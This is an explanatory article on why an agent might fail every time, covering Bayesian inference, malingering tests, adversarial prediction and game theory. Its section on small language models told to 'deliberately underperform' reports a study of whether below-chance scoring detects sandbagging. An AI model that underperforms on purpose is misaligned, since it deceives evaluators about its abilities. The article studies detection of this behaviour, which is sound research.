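# Reliable failure caused by an adversary rather than by the failing agent's goals

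## What it means for an agent to fail every time

Reliable failure is a pattern in which an agent does badly at a task on every or nearly every attempt, although blind guessing would sometimes succeed. An example is a player that loses 100 games out of 100 in an even contest. Such a record often means that the player knows how to win and is losing on purpose, since ordinary bad play would produce some wins. But it can also mean that an opponent has learned the player's weaknesses. This is why some programs that play Go at a superhuman level lose almost every game to opponents that amateurs can beat.

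### Agents, goals and the level of chance

An agent is a system that selects actions, such as a person or a chess program. An agent's policy is the rule by which it turns what it observes into actions. The policy determines what the agent would do even in situations that never arise, so watching it play 100 games reveals only how it acts in the situations that came up in those games.

An agent's goal is the outcome it chooses its actions to bring about. Competence is the ability to bring about an outcome, and it can serve any goal. The skill that lets a chess player find the best move also lets her find the worst one, since both require ranking the moves. An observer sees only the behaviour that the goal and the competence produce together.

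The chance level of a task is the score an agent should expect from choosing at random. It is 50 per cent on yes-or-no questions, 25 per cent on questions with four options, and one in a million for guessing a safe's six-digit code. A hundred wrong answers in a row to yes-or-no questions therefore need a special explanation, but a hundred wrong codes in a row do not, because almost anyone who did not know the code would produce them.

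### From perfect failure to the opposite goal

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence* (2007) gives the best-known argument that an agent needs knowledge to fail reliably. Yudkowsky imagines a person who gives the wrong answer to 99.99 per cent of yes-or-no questions. A listener who reversed every answer would be right 99.99 per cent of the time. Reversing an answer takes no knowledge of the subject, so the person must have gathered good evidence and reasoned well from it before saying the wrong thing. "They would have to be superintelligent to be that stupid," Yudkowsky writes, and he compares ordinary incompetence to a broken engine, which does not make a car race backwards.

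He was criticising the habit of dismissing an idea because foolish people believe it. Foolish people's errors do not follow the truth closely enough for reversing their beliefs to be a useful guide. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence* makes the same point in terms of chance. Random answers to true-or-false questions still score 50 per cent, and faulty reasoning is not wrong so dependably that a listener could find the truth by negating its conclusions.

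Scott Alexander accepts most of this in his reply, *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* (2011), but thinks the essay is too strong. People assert some claims whether or not they are true, because the claims flatter a group or belong to a creed. Alexander imagines two Mormon archaeologists, one reporting evidence that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, the other that Zulus descend from Aboriginal Australians. The two claims sound about equally odd, but Alexander would pay more attention to the one about the Zulus, since Mormon belief gives nobody a reason to invent it. Learning of a bias can cancel the weight of someone's testimony, but on his account it cannot make a claim less probable than it was before anyone spoke. A commenter on the piece gives the exception of a pathological liar. If a speaker reliably says the opposite of the truth, her statements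 are evidence against what she claims, though she must know the truth to avoid it so reliably.

So far the argument concerns only knowledge, not goals. The usual inference adds two steps. The first is that the failing agent itself has the knowledge. The second is that an agent that can succeed but fails every time must be using its ability in order to fail. Clinicians reason this way when they test whether a patient is faking memory loss.

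*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a case in which the inference would have been correct. The researchers were using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its outputs earn more of a numerical reward, to train language models on tasks that included continuing a text in a positive tone. A code change accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty that regulates how far a model drifts from ordinary language. The model therefore optimized for negative sentiment while still writing natural prose. The researchers found it remarkable that the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". Gibberish would have suggested that the model had lost its ability to write, whereas producing fluent, negative text required the same command of language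 as producing fluent, positive text. The researchers could also find the reversed sign in their code, but most observers of a failing agent have no such evidence.

The weak step in the inference is its assumption about who has the knowledge. Yudkowsky's wording attributes all of it to the person who answers, which is fair as long as whoever asks the questions is indifferent to the result. But suppose a quizmaster has a list of the person's misconceptions and asks only about those. The person gets every question wrong, and a listener who reverses the answers gets every question right, because the quizmaster knew which questions the person would get wrong.

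### Incapacity, a goal of failing, and an adversary

There are therefore three explanations to compare, and they differ in the records they lead one to expect.

Incapacity means that the agent lacks the knowledge or skill to do better, and nobody is exploiting that. Its choices are not reliably related to the right ones, so it scores near chance. In a series of 100 even games, it will lose about 50, and in roughly 96 of every 100 such series it will lose between 40 and 60. A fixed misconception can lower its score on related questions, but over a wide range of questions it will still get some right by luck.

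A deliberate loser is an agent that uses its competence to fail on purpose. A skilled one loses every game, while a clumsy one loses well over half and occasionally wins because it fails to find the losing move. A deliberate loser might also win a few games on purpose to hide what it is doing.

An adversary is another agent or process optimized, through training, study or design, to make a particular agent fail. An exploited agent aims to succeed but fails because an adversary uses its weaknesses. Its record against that adversary can be as bad as that of an agent that loses on purpose, while its results elsewhere stay ordinary or even excellent. Exploitation requires some incapacity in the agent, but the adversary makes the effect much worse. A weakness that would leave the agent at about the chance level if nobody used it can make the agent lose every game against an adversary.

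### The coin-matching game

A simple game called matching pennies shows the problem. The agent and its opponent each have a coin. In every round, each secretly turns their coin to heads or tails, and then both reveal their coins at the same time. The opponent wins the round if the coins match, and the agent wins if they differ. A series lasts 100 rounds.

The agent wants to win, and its policy is to alternate between heads and tails. The opponent has worked this out by watching earlier series, so it matches the agent's choice every time, and the agent loses all 100 rounds.

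An agent that tossed its coin fairly would lose each round with probability one half, whatever the opponent did. The probability of it losing all 100 rounds is 2^-100, or about 8 x 10^-31. Even if a billion such series had finished every second since the universe began, probably none would have been all losses.

The players could show the same coins for different reasons. The opponent might alternate out of habit, without thinking about the agent, while the agent, who wants to lose, has noticed the habit and shows whatever the opponent is about to show. The record would again be two identical rows of alternating heads and tails, and nothing in it would indicate which player was following the other.

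### What Bayes' rule does with 100 losses

Bayes' rule describes how evidence changes the probabilities of competing explanations. Each explanation's prior probability is multiplied by the probability of the evidence under that explanation, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. An observer of the coin game might start out thinking incapacity is by far the most likely explanation, exploitation much less likely, and deliberate losing much less likely still. Here, an incapable agent chooses at random, while an exploited agent and a deliberately losing agent are both certain to lose every round.

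| Explanation | Probability before play | Probability it gives to 100 losses | Probability after play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incapacity | 0.90 | 8 x 10^-31 | 7 x 10^-30 |
| Exploited agent | 0.08 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Deliberate loser | 0.02 | 1 | 0.20 |

Incapacity has all but vanished, and an observer who had begun with far more confidence in it would have ended in much the same place. Exploitation was four times as likely as deliberate losing before play, and it is four times as likely afterwards. For any two explanations the rule takes this form:

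odds after = odds before x (probability of the record under one explanation / probability of the record under the other)

An exploited agent and a deliberate loser would both lose every time with probability 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a record of constant losses leaves the odds between the two explanations unchanged. A trusting observer and a suspicious one can watch the same 100 losses and agree that chance didn't cause them, yet still disagree about the agent's aims exactly as much as before.

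More rounds would not help reveal the agent's goal. Each loss halves the odds in favour of incapacity, so with the starting figures in the table, ten losses are enough to bring it below one per cent. The other ninety, or a million more, would only make it safer to rule out incapacity. Yudkowsky's essay applies the same principle to flying-saucer cults, which he argues would spring up whether or not there were flying saucers, so their existence is not evidence either way. Likewise, perfect failure is not evidence about the agent's goal whenever a capable adversary could be causing it.

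The fraction equals one because the table makes the adversary and the deliberate loser equally skilled. If the adversary instead predicts the agent without error, while a deliberate loser matches the opponent's coin in only 99% of rounds, the deliberate loser has a probability of 0.99^100, about 0.37, of losing all 100 rounds. A perfect record of losses then shifts the odds towards exploitation by a factor of 2.7, or by about 170 if the deliberate loser matches the coin in only 95% of rounds. If the skills were reversed, the odds would shift towards deliberate losing by the same factors. An observer who knows from other evidence how skilled each party is can therefore learn something from the record.

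The figure for chance also assumes that the agent's coin is random afresh in every round. If two players both alternate by habit and happen to start on the same side, they will match 100 times without either having worked anything out. Given the two habits, the probability of this is one half. The example rules out this coincidence by stipulating that the opponent studied the agent beforehand. An observer who didn't know that would have to consider coincidence, at least for a pattern as common as alternation. It would be far harder to believe if the matching sequences were long and irregular.

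The ambiguity remains even if an observer knows a person's entire policy, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat the policy as the product of two hidden parts, a reward function R and a "planner" p. The reward function gives a number to each action in each situation. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, so the policy is p(R), and it contains all the person's rationality and biases. Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. To prove it, they take a planner that outputs the given policy whatever the reward function is. So the alternating coin player could want to win, want to lose or want nothing.

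Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations does not settle what an agent's goals are, even if that planner looks contrived. For any planner p, they define a reversed planner, -p, which does with each goal what p would do with the opposite goal. Giving -p the reversed reward function produces the original policy, because the two reversals cancel, and the description grows only by the short instruction to reverse both parts. The explanation that a person pursues a goal sensibly is therefore about as simple as the explanation that they have the opposite goal and get everything backwards. To choose between them, an observer needs assumptions about goals or planning that observed behaviour alone does not supply.

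People make such assumptions all the time, and in the coin game it helps a lot to assume only that an agent pursues its goal tolerably well where it has the means to. The exploited agent and the deliberate loser then have different policies, since the exploited agent alternates regardless of the opponent and the deliberate loser copies the opponent's coin. The two policies still produce the same move in every round against an opponent that alternates in step with the agent.

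## Why scoring below chance takes information, and who may hold it

An observer who has an answer key can state the inference from failure to intent more exactly than one who has only a record of lost games. Suppose a respondent, meaning an agent that takes a test, scores far below chance. The argument that she failed on purpose has four steps:

1. The score is too far below chance to be bad luck.
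2. Such a low score requires a link between the answers she gave and the right answers.
3. That link runs through her own knowledge of the right answers.
4. Therefore she knew the right answers and avoided them.

Say that she answers 50 questions with two options each and gets 10 right, where a guesser would average 25. To find how often a guesser would do this badly, one counts the ways of getting 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10 answers right, then divides by the number of possible sequences of right and wrong answers:

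P(10 or fewer right) = [C(50,0) + C(50,1) + ... + C(50,10)] / 2^50 ≈ 1.2 x 10^-5

Here C(50,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 50 answers are right. About one guesser in 84,000 would score 10 or lower. This calculation, the binomial test, treats the answers as 50 independent guesses. If every question depended on the same fact, a respondent guessing at that fact would have a one-half chance of getting all 50 wrong.

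Information theory measures the link between her answers and the right ones in bits. One bit settles a question with two equally likely options. If she gets a fraction a of such questions right, and her errors fall evenly on both options, each answer carries this many bits about the truth:

1 + a log2(a) + (1 - a) log2(1 - a)

Answers that are right half the time carry no information. At an accuracy of 0.2 they carry 0.28 bits, the same as at 0.8, because a listener could reverse them and be right 80 per cent of the time.

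With more than two options, reliably failing takes much less information than reliably succeeding. On a ten-option question, a respondent who is always right supplies 3.3 bits, while one who is always wrong may supply only 0.15, since ruling out one option still leaves nine. To fail, she only has to recognise one wrong option, which she can do without knowing the right one. A score of zero on such a test therefore shows at most that she knew something about the answers.

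### Forced-choice tests for faked memory loss

Neuropsychologists use the four-step argument to look for malingering, which is faking or exaggerating symptoms for an outside gain such as a disability payment. They give the patient a symptom validity test, which looks like a memory test but is easy for most people with real memory problems. In the forced-choice version, the patient must pick one answer from a fixed set, usually of two, even if she says she remembers nothing.

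In the Victoria Symptom Validity Test, for example, a computer shows a five-digit number for five seconds. After a delay of up to 15 seconds, it shows the number again beside a false one, and the patient has to pick the one she saw before. On the 24 easy items, the two numbers have no digits in common. On the 24 hard items, the false number is the true one with two digits swapped. A guesser has about a 3 per cent chance of getting 7 or fewer of the hard items right, and examiners treat a score that low as significantly below chance.

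*Victoria Symptom Validity Test Performance in a Heterogenous Clinical Sample* (Loring, Larrabee and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the scores of patients at an American teaching hospital. Doctors had referred most of them for ordinary clinical reasons. Lawyers, workers' compensation schemes or disability insurers had referred another 25, who therefore had more reason to look impaired.

| Score on the 24 hard items | All 346 clinical referrals | The 50 of these with dementia | The 25 referred by lawyers, compensation schemes or insurers |
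|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower (below chance) | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 8 to 15 (around chance) | 37 | 6 | 5 |
| 16 or higher (above chance) | 308 | 44 | 15 |

Luck could explain the single low score among the clinical referrals. If all 38 who scored 15 or lower were guessing, we would expect about one of them to score 7 or below. Luck can't plausibly explain five such scores among the 25 other patients, four of whom got no more than 5 items right. The patients with dementia averaged 20.3 out of 24, so the swapped digits did not mislead people with poor memories into choosing the wrong number.

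Daniel Slick, Elisabeth Sherman and Grant Iverson used this reasoning in their 1999 criteria for malingering, which became the most widely accepted in the field. They called a case "definite" malingering only if the score fell below a confidence interval of at least 90 per cent around chance. In the *American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology (AACN) 2021 consensus statement on validity assessment*, Sweet, Heilbronner and colleagues still hold that a score significantly below chance indicates "a willful avoidance of the correct response". They attribute it to high effort in a counter-productive direction, and object to calling it "poor effort".

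Avoiding the right answers does not show why the patient avoided them. Sweet and colleagues conclude that she was malingering only if she also stood to gain. Sherman, Slick and Iverson (2020), in *Multidimensional Malingering Criteria for Neuropsychological Assessment*, point out that people with factitious disorder, who feign illness without an outside reward, also deceive their doctors deliberately. A patient who confused the two response keys could get the same score without deceiving anyone, because she would know the right answers and miss nearly all of them while trying her best. Similarly, the language model with the flipped reward sign wrote fluent negative text although nobody wanted it to.

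Neuropsychologists also disagree about how low a score must be to rule out luck. Binder and Chafetz (2017), in *Determination of the smoking gun of intent*, argue for raising the significance level from 0.05 to 0.20. On a 50-question test, this moves the cut-off from 18 right answers to 21, and about 16 per cent of guessers would score 21 or lower. A cut-off that high is defensible only if honest patients seldom guess, which the dementia patients' scores suggest is true.

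### Why many malingerers do not score below chance

When Slick, Sherman and Iverson wrote their criteria, they expected a significant proportion of malingerers to score below chance. Later research did not support this, and Sherman and colleagues now accept that the standard misses many malingerers, if not most. They dropped the "definite" category in 2020. A single below-chance score can still meet their requirement for evidence from performance tests, but a patient with milder failures must fail at least two.

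A malingerer wants to look impaired, which doesn't require the lowest possible score. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that a substantial proportion of malingerers deliberately randomise their answers. They then score at about chance, as a person with a genuine impairment would. The dissertation *Detection of Malingering on Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices* compared people told to fake impairment with brain-injured patients and healthy volunteers, and found that below-chance responding was the least helpful of its methods for spotting the fakers.

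The rate of below-chance scores also depends on the test. Greve, Binder and Bianchini (2009), in *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests*, compared three tests in 1,032 people undergoing forensic examination. Below-chance scores were more common on two of the tests than on the third, and within those two, they were more common on the sections that seemed harder. Malingerers may think a wrong answer to a hard question looks more believable. A score at or above chance is weak evidence that a patient is honest.

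### When the test-maker supplies the knowledge

Clinicians can reasonably assume that any knowledge behind a low score belongs to the patient, because the publisher fixes the test's items in advance and nobody has chosen them to match her particular mistakes. Without that safeguard, the third step of the argument can fail even though the first two hold, as it does with the quizmaster who asks only about a person's misconceptions. The quizmaster can do the same to a respondent who has no misconceptions but answers by a fixed rule.

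Imagine 1,000 two-option questions on a subject the respondent knows nothing about. The options are in random order, and she always picks the first, so she would get about 500 right. A test-maker who has the answer key and knows her rule selects 50 questions from the 500 or so on which the first option is wrong, and she scores 0 out of 50.

A guesser would get all 50 questions wrong with probability 2^-50, or about 9 x 10^-16, so luck doesn't explain her score, and you could work out every right answer from hers. But she doesn't know any of the right answers and isn't trying to avoid them. She would get about 53 per cent of the 950 questions the test-maker left out right by applying the same rule.

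All the knowledge that made her score below chance went into selecting the questions. If the test-maker had drawn 50 of the 1,000 questions at random, the probability that she would get all of them wrong would have been about 2 x 10^-16. To reliably pick only questions she gets wrong, the test-maker had to use both the answer key and some knowledge of how she answers.

However, the test-maker need not understand her rule. They could give her all 1,000 questions, mark them, and keep 50 that she got wrong. This works because she repeats her errors. A respondent who guessed afresh each time would get about 25 of those 50 right on the second attempt.

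The four-step argument is sound enough for clinical use if it adds the condition that nobody used knowledge of the respondent's errors to choose the questions. But an observer cannot tell from the score how the questions were chosen.

### Questions selected because a model failed them

AI researchers do select questions in this way. Lin and colleagues (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, built a benchmark, or standard test for comparing models, out of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. They tried candidate questions on GPT-3-175B, a language model from OpenAI, and discarded questions that it answered correctly. This filter produced 437 questions, and they added another 380 without filtering. GPT-3's poor score on the 437 therefore reflects the choice of questions as well as the model's weaknesses. Models usually answer TruthfulQA in their own words, so there is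 no fixed chance level to fall below.

One reply is that such a filter should have less effect on new models and fresh questions, because it picks out the errors of one model. The evidence partly supports this. *WebGPT* (2021) reports that versions of GPT-3 trained to search the web all gave a higher share of truthful answers on the benchmark than any of the plain GPT-3 models. But web search and further training could have raised the scores even if the filter had no effect. The paper also used human judges for WebGPT and an automated measure for GPT-3, so the comparison cannot isolate the filter's effect.

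In *Benchmark Inflation* (2024), two models from the GPT-3 family did significantly better on the unfiltered questions than on the filtered ones. The researchers wanted to write new questions matching the old ones, to see whether models' scores would hold up. They could do this only for the unfiltered questions, because matching the filtered ones required the version of GPT-3 that did the filtering, which was no longer available. Anyone who wants new questions as hard for a model as the ones selected using it needs access to that model.

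The effect may persist on other models, since a misconception common in human writing can mislead many models trained on that writing. A model that answers wrongly may also still have information about the right answer. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) compares two ways of choosing an answer from the same model. One takes the answer the model rates most probable, and the other takes the answer whose probability the question raises the most. For LLaMA-2 7B, a small model from Meta, the second method gave the right answer to 313 questions that the first got wrong. The model's probabilities contained clues to those answers, but nothing suggests that the model used the clues to avoid them. The four-step argument requires that the respondent used her knowledge to choose wrong answers, not merely that she had it.

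### Small language models told to do badly

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether the clinical method would expose sandbagging, which is when a language model underperforms on purpose. Three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, answered 500 questions in each of four subjects from MMLU-Pro, a graduate-level benchmark. Each question had ten options, so chance accuracy was 0.10.

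Every model answered every question under four conditions, for a total of 24,000 trials. In one, the prompt simply asked for an answer. In another, it told the model to "deliberately underperform" and act like a much weaker model. In a third, it warned the model that evaluators would scrutinise its errors but did not ask it to fail. In the fourth, Cacioli assigned each question one of three prompts, which told the model either to answer as a struggling student, to disagree with the consensus answer, or to pick the option least likely to be correct.

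Before collecting data, Cacioli registered a prediction that at least 3 of the 12 combinations of model and subject would score significantly below chance under instructions to underperform, but none did.

| Model and subject | Ordinary request | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, physics | 0.338 | 0.268 | 0.030 |
| Qwen, law | 0.300 | 0.306 | 0.120 |
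| Qwen, psychology | 0.632 | 0.616 | 0.054 |
| Qwen, economics | 0.546 | 0.548 | 0.024 |
| Llama, physics | 0.274 | 0.166 | 0.108 |
| Llama, law | 0.264 | 0.156 | 0.151 |
| Llama, psychology | 0.576 | 0.418 | 0.343 |
| Llama, economics | 0.492 | 0.300 | 0.247 |
| Phi, physics | 0.257 | 0.224 | 0.054 |
| Phi, law | 0.274 | 0.238 | 0.084 |
| Phi, psychology | 0.626 | 0.604 | 0.030 |
| Phi, economics | 0.522 | 0.512 | 0.030 |

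When told to underperform, Qwen and Phi mostly gave the same answers as under the ordinary request, on 61 to 89 per cent of questions depending on the subject. Llama did change its behaviour, but mainly by favouring certain positions in the list, choosing option E or F 58 per cent of the time wherever the right answer was. In physics, the instruction to do badly raised its accuracy by 32.7 percentage points on questions where E was correct and lowered it by 22.7 points where A was correct.

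A position habit of this kind pulls a score towards chance, not below it. A respondent that always chose E would get about a tenth of the questions right if the correct answers were spread evenly over the ten positions. But an examiner who knew the habit could put every correct answer somewhere other than E, and the respondent would score zero without having looked at the content of any option.

The instruction to pick the least likely option had a much stronger effect on Qwen and Phi, with accuracy as low as 0.024 for Qwen in economics. Llama never fell below chance under this instruction, and neither did Qwen in law. Each score comes from only about 167 questions, so only the four scores of 0.030 or lower would pass Cacioli's threshold after correction for multiple tests, although he writes that all the Qwen and Phi results would. The overall effect is still clear. Across the four subjects,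 Qwen got about 38 of 668 questions right and Phi about 33, while guessing would give about 67. A guesser would do as badly as either model less than once in 5,000 attempts.

These scores may only show that the two models can recognise bad options among the ten, though Cacioli takes them as proof that the models can recognise right answers and avoid them. Phi answered 26 per cent of the physics questions correctly under the ordinary request, yet it avoided the right answer on 95 per cent of them when told to pick the least likely option. It can't have known the right answer in most of those cases, unless the ordinary request greatly understated its knowledge. The experiment does show that a model can have the information needed to score below chance and not use it when told simply to do badly.

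The null result applies to small models that received one instruction and had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first. Larger models may respond to the same instruction by working out the right answer and avoiding it. None of the three models had its own reason to fail, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a model trained to hide its abilities would do. Cacioli also kept the options in their original order, which makes it hard to tell whether the models favored E itself or the tempting wrong answers that may often have appeared there. He proposes a follow-up study that shuffles the options to test whether a model keeps choosing the same letters or avoids the right answer wherever it appears.

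## How an opponent can force a predictable agent to fail

If an opponent can compute what an agent will say next and also decides what the right answer will be, it can make the agent wrong in every round, however capable the agent is. A test-maker who can only choose among existing questions needs a large stock of them to make a respondent fail every question asked, but this opponent doesn't.

### The diagonal argument

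Suppose an agent has to predict a sequence of zeros and ones. Before each round it sees the sequence so far and names the next symbol. It is deterministic, meaning that the same past always leads it to the same prediction. Write p(x1...xn) for its prediction after the first n symbols. The opponent picks the symbols by this rule:

x1 = 1 - p(no symbols yet)

x(n+1) = 1 - p(x1...xn)

The opponent makes each symbol the opposite of the agent's prediction, so the agent is always wrong. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) gives this proof. Mathematicians call such proofs diagonal arguments, after Georg Cantor's method of building a sequence that differs from the first sequence on a list in its first place, from the second in its second place, and so on.

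The proof holds however skilled the agent is, even if it studies its mistakes and spends a year on each prediction. If it notices that it is always wrong and starts predicting the opposite, it is still following a deterministic rule, so the opponent can compute its next prediction.

One sensible-looking rule for the coin-matching game, called follow-the-leader, is to show whichever side of the coin would have lost less often so far. An agent that follows this rule and breaks ties with heads opens with heads, and the opponent matches it. Heads now has one loss, so the agent switches to tails, and the opponent matches that too. The sides are tied again, so the agent returns to heads. It keeps alternating and loses all 100 rounds, although showing heads every time would have lost only 50 against the same coins. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) gives a similar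 example, in which the rule loses almost every round while each fixed choice loses about half.

An opponent needs information about an agent to make it fail reliably, just as a test-taker needs to know the answers to reliably score below chance. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) shows that for any deterministic predictor, each possible pattern of right and wrong predictions comes from exactly one sequence. Only one of the 2^100 binary sequences of length 100 therefore makes the agent wrong every time, and an opponent who knew nothing about the agent would almost certainly not choose it.

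The opponent needs to know only the agent's program. Legg proves that the shortest program for the defeating sequence is at most a fixed amount longer than the shortest program for the agent. The extra length covers the instructions to run the agent and reverse its output. A simple agent therefore always has a simple opponent that defeats it.

### From inductive logic to weather forecasts

The argument first came up in the search for a perfect method of learning. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used it against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which aimed to define how strongly evidence supports a prediction. As Sterkenburg (2018) explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam took Carnap's aim to be a "universal learning machine" and set out to prove that none could exist.

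Putnam required that a computer be able to carry out the method, and that the method eventually give a probability above one half to the next instance of any true pattern a computer could generate. Sterkenburg's version of the proof builds a pattern case by case. At each step, one computes the method's probability that the next case has a given property, and makes the property absent exactly when that probability is above one half. The method's probability for what actually happens then never rises above one half. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, published a year after Putnam's paper, learns every computable sequence, but no computer can carry it out exactly.

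A related result in statistics concerns calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30 per cent of the days to which she gave a 30 per cent chance of rain. Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no forecasting rule of the kind he considered is calibrated for every possible sequence of weather. In his example, the chance of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it, so it might rain on 70 per cent of the days with a 20 per cent forecast. Philip Dawid concluded in a comment on the note that there is "no universal algorithm" for induction.

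Oakes's forecaster is miscalibrated but would still forecast well on some days. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, describes a harsher case in which it snows exactly when the forecast chance of snow is below one half. Anyone who predicted snow whenever the forecast was one half or higher, and no snow otherwise, would be wrong every day.

### What hidden coins change

The agent can escape by using chance. Suppose that in each round of the coin-matching game it tosses a fair coin and hides the result until the opponent has chosen. If the opponent shows heads with probability q, the probability that the coins match is

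q x 1/2 + (1 - q) x 1/2 = 1/2

The q cancels out, so the opponent cannot affect the agent's chances. The agent loses 50 rounds out of 100 on average, even if the opponent has read its source code.

Random coin tosses protect an agent only if the opponent can't predict them. Most programs get their "random" numbers from a deterministic procedure that starts from a number called a seed. An opponent who has the seed can compute every toss in advance, so the diagonal argument applies again.

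The order of events matters for the same reason. Belot points out that randomizing does not help a forecaster if the weather responds to the probability she finally announces. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra studied a variant in which the opponent must fix the outcome before seeing the forecaster's random draw. According to *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (2024), theirs was the first algorithm whose calibration error shrinks towards zero even when an adversary generates the outcomes, and no deterministic algorithm can do this by the usual measure of calibration error.

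An opponent can make even a randomized agent predict badly. Leshem proves that for any computable predictor that uses probabilities, there is a computable sequence on which its expected number of errors is at least a third of the rounds, while another predictor gets that sequence entirely right. The figure is a third only because the opponent in his proof estimates the agent's probabilities to within one sixth. With finer estimates, the opponent can bring the expected error rate as close to one half as it likes. It can push the agent below chance only to the extent that it can foresee the agent's choices.

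An agent must be very predictable to lose every round of a long series. To have an even chance of winning 100 rounds in a row, an opponent must predict each choice correctly with a probability of at least 0.993.

### What a regret bound guarantees

Choosing each move by flipping a fair coin is safe, but it misses easy wins against a weak opponent. If the opponent always shows heads, the agent still loses half the rounds on average, although always showing tails would win them all. Randomized weighted majority, a learning algorithm, keeps most of the safety and can also take advantage of a weak opponent. It belongs to a family of methods that Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012) survey in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*.

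The agent starts with N simple strategies, called experts, and gives each a weight of 1. After every round, it reduces the weight of each expert that would have lost, multiplying it by a fixed number below one. In the next round, it picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows that expert's choice.

Regret is the agent's losses minus those of the best single expert in hindsight. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that if the agent sets the multiplier to suit the number of rounds, n, then

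expected losses - losses of the best expert ≤ √(n ln N / 2)

Suppose the two experts are "always heads" and "always tails". Exactly one of them loses each round, so the better one loses at most 50 rounds out of 100. The bound adds about 5.9, so the agent loses at most 56 rounds on average, and at most 71 with 99 per cent probability. Arora and colleagues stress that the bound on average losses holds even if the adversary knows the agent's current probabilities. If the opponent always shows heads, "always tails" never loses, so the agent loses at most about six rounds on average.

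The guarantee depends on choosing the expert at random. A deterministic version follows the side with more weight, and Arora and colleagues bound its mistakes at slightly more than twice those of the best expert. If the best expert makes 50 mistakes in 100 rounds, this bound allows the agent to lose every round, and the diagonal argument shows that an opponent can make that happen. Thomas Cover found the square-root rate in 1965 for a case with two experts, and no algorithm can improve much on it in general.

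However, an agent can have low regret and still do badly. The regret calculation scores each expert against the moves the opponent actually made, but an opponent who reacts might have moved differently against that expert. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) describes an algorithm that minimizes regret while "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

In a different game, the opponent can make every later round unwinnable if the agent opens with heads. The agent opens with heads and loses the next 99 rounds. Every expert also loses when scored on those rounds, so the agent's regret is at most one. Policy regret corrects for this by comparing the agent's result with what would have happened if it had followed another strategy from the start, including how the opponent would have responded. An agent that opened with tails might have won most of the rounds,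 so the policy regret is large.

The 2012 paper proves that an agent that sees only the results of its own choices cannot always keep policy regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds. It can if the opponent's memory is limited. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) assumes such an opponent, which reacts only to the agent's last m policies. If the agent uses one policy for m episodes, the opponent's response settles, and the agent can learn what that policy earns.

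### Minimax value, best response and exploitability

How badly an opponent can make an agent perform depends on both the rules of the game and the agent's policy, and game theory separates these two effects. A best response to a policy is a strategy that does best against it. If the agent in the coin-matching game shows heads at random with probability p, the opponent's best response is to always show the more likely side, which wins a share of the rounds equal to the larger of p and 1 - p. The agent minimizes that share by choosing p = 1/2.

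The result, one half, is the game's minimax value to the opponent, which is the lowest share the agent can hold the opponent to even if the opponent knows the agent's policy and responds as well as possible. John von Neumann proved that in any finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, this value equals the most the opponent can guarantee itself if it must commit to a policy first.

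A policy's exploitability is the opponent's payoff from a best response minus the minimax value. The best response to the alternating agent is to alternate in step with it, which wins every round. The agent's exploitability is therefore 1 - 1/2 = 1/2 per round, or 50 extra wins in a series of 100, which is the maximum for any policy in this game.

| Agent's policy | Best response | Opponent's share of wins | Exploitability | Probability of losing all 100 rounds |
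|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates | Alternate in step | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Alternates, but departs from the pattern at random in a tenth of rounds | Alternate in step | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3 x 10^-5 |
| Shows heads at random in 60 per cent of rounds | Always heads | 0.6 | 0.1 | 7 x 10^-23 |
| Tosses a fair coin | Anything | 0.5 | 0 | 8 x 10^-31 |

Exploitability measures the worst case, so an observer may learn little from it about the agent's usual results. The alternating agent, for example, wins half its rounds against an opponent who chooses by coin toss. An agent can also lose every time without being exploitable if its position is hopeless, as when a chess player always has to start from a lost endgame.

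### Why self-play does not remove every weakness

In self-play, an agent trains by playing against copies of itself. This should expose weaknesses, because a copy that found one would win and the agent would have to adapt. In some idealized versions, play provably converges to an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit.

In fictitious play, which dates from the early 1950s, each player responds as well as possible to the record of the other's past moves. In the coin-matching game, the players' overall frequencies of heads and tails provably approach one half. But in any single round, a fictitious player is using the follow-the-leader rule, so an outsider who knows the rule can beat it every time. To be safe, the agent would have to choose at random, using the long-run frequencies as probabilities.

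The number of rounds needed is another obstacle. Arora and colleagues show that weighted majority comes within δ of the minimax value after 16 ln(N)/δ² rounds, where N is the number of complete strategies available and the opponent always makes a best response. With two sides of a coin and δ = 0.01, this takes about 111,000 rounds. Go has about 10^172 possible states, and a complete strategy must give a move for each. Even with only two possible moves in each state, the formula would require more than 10^175 rounds for δ = 0.1.

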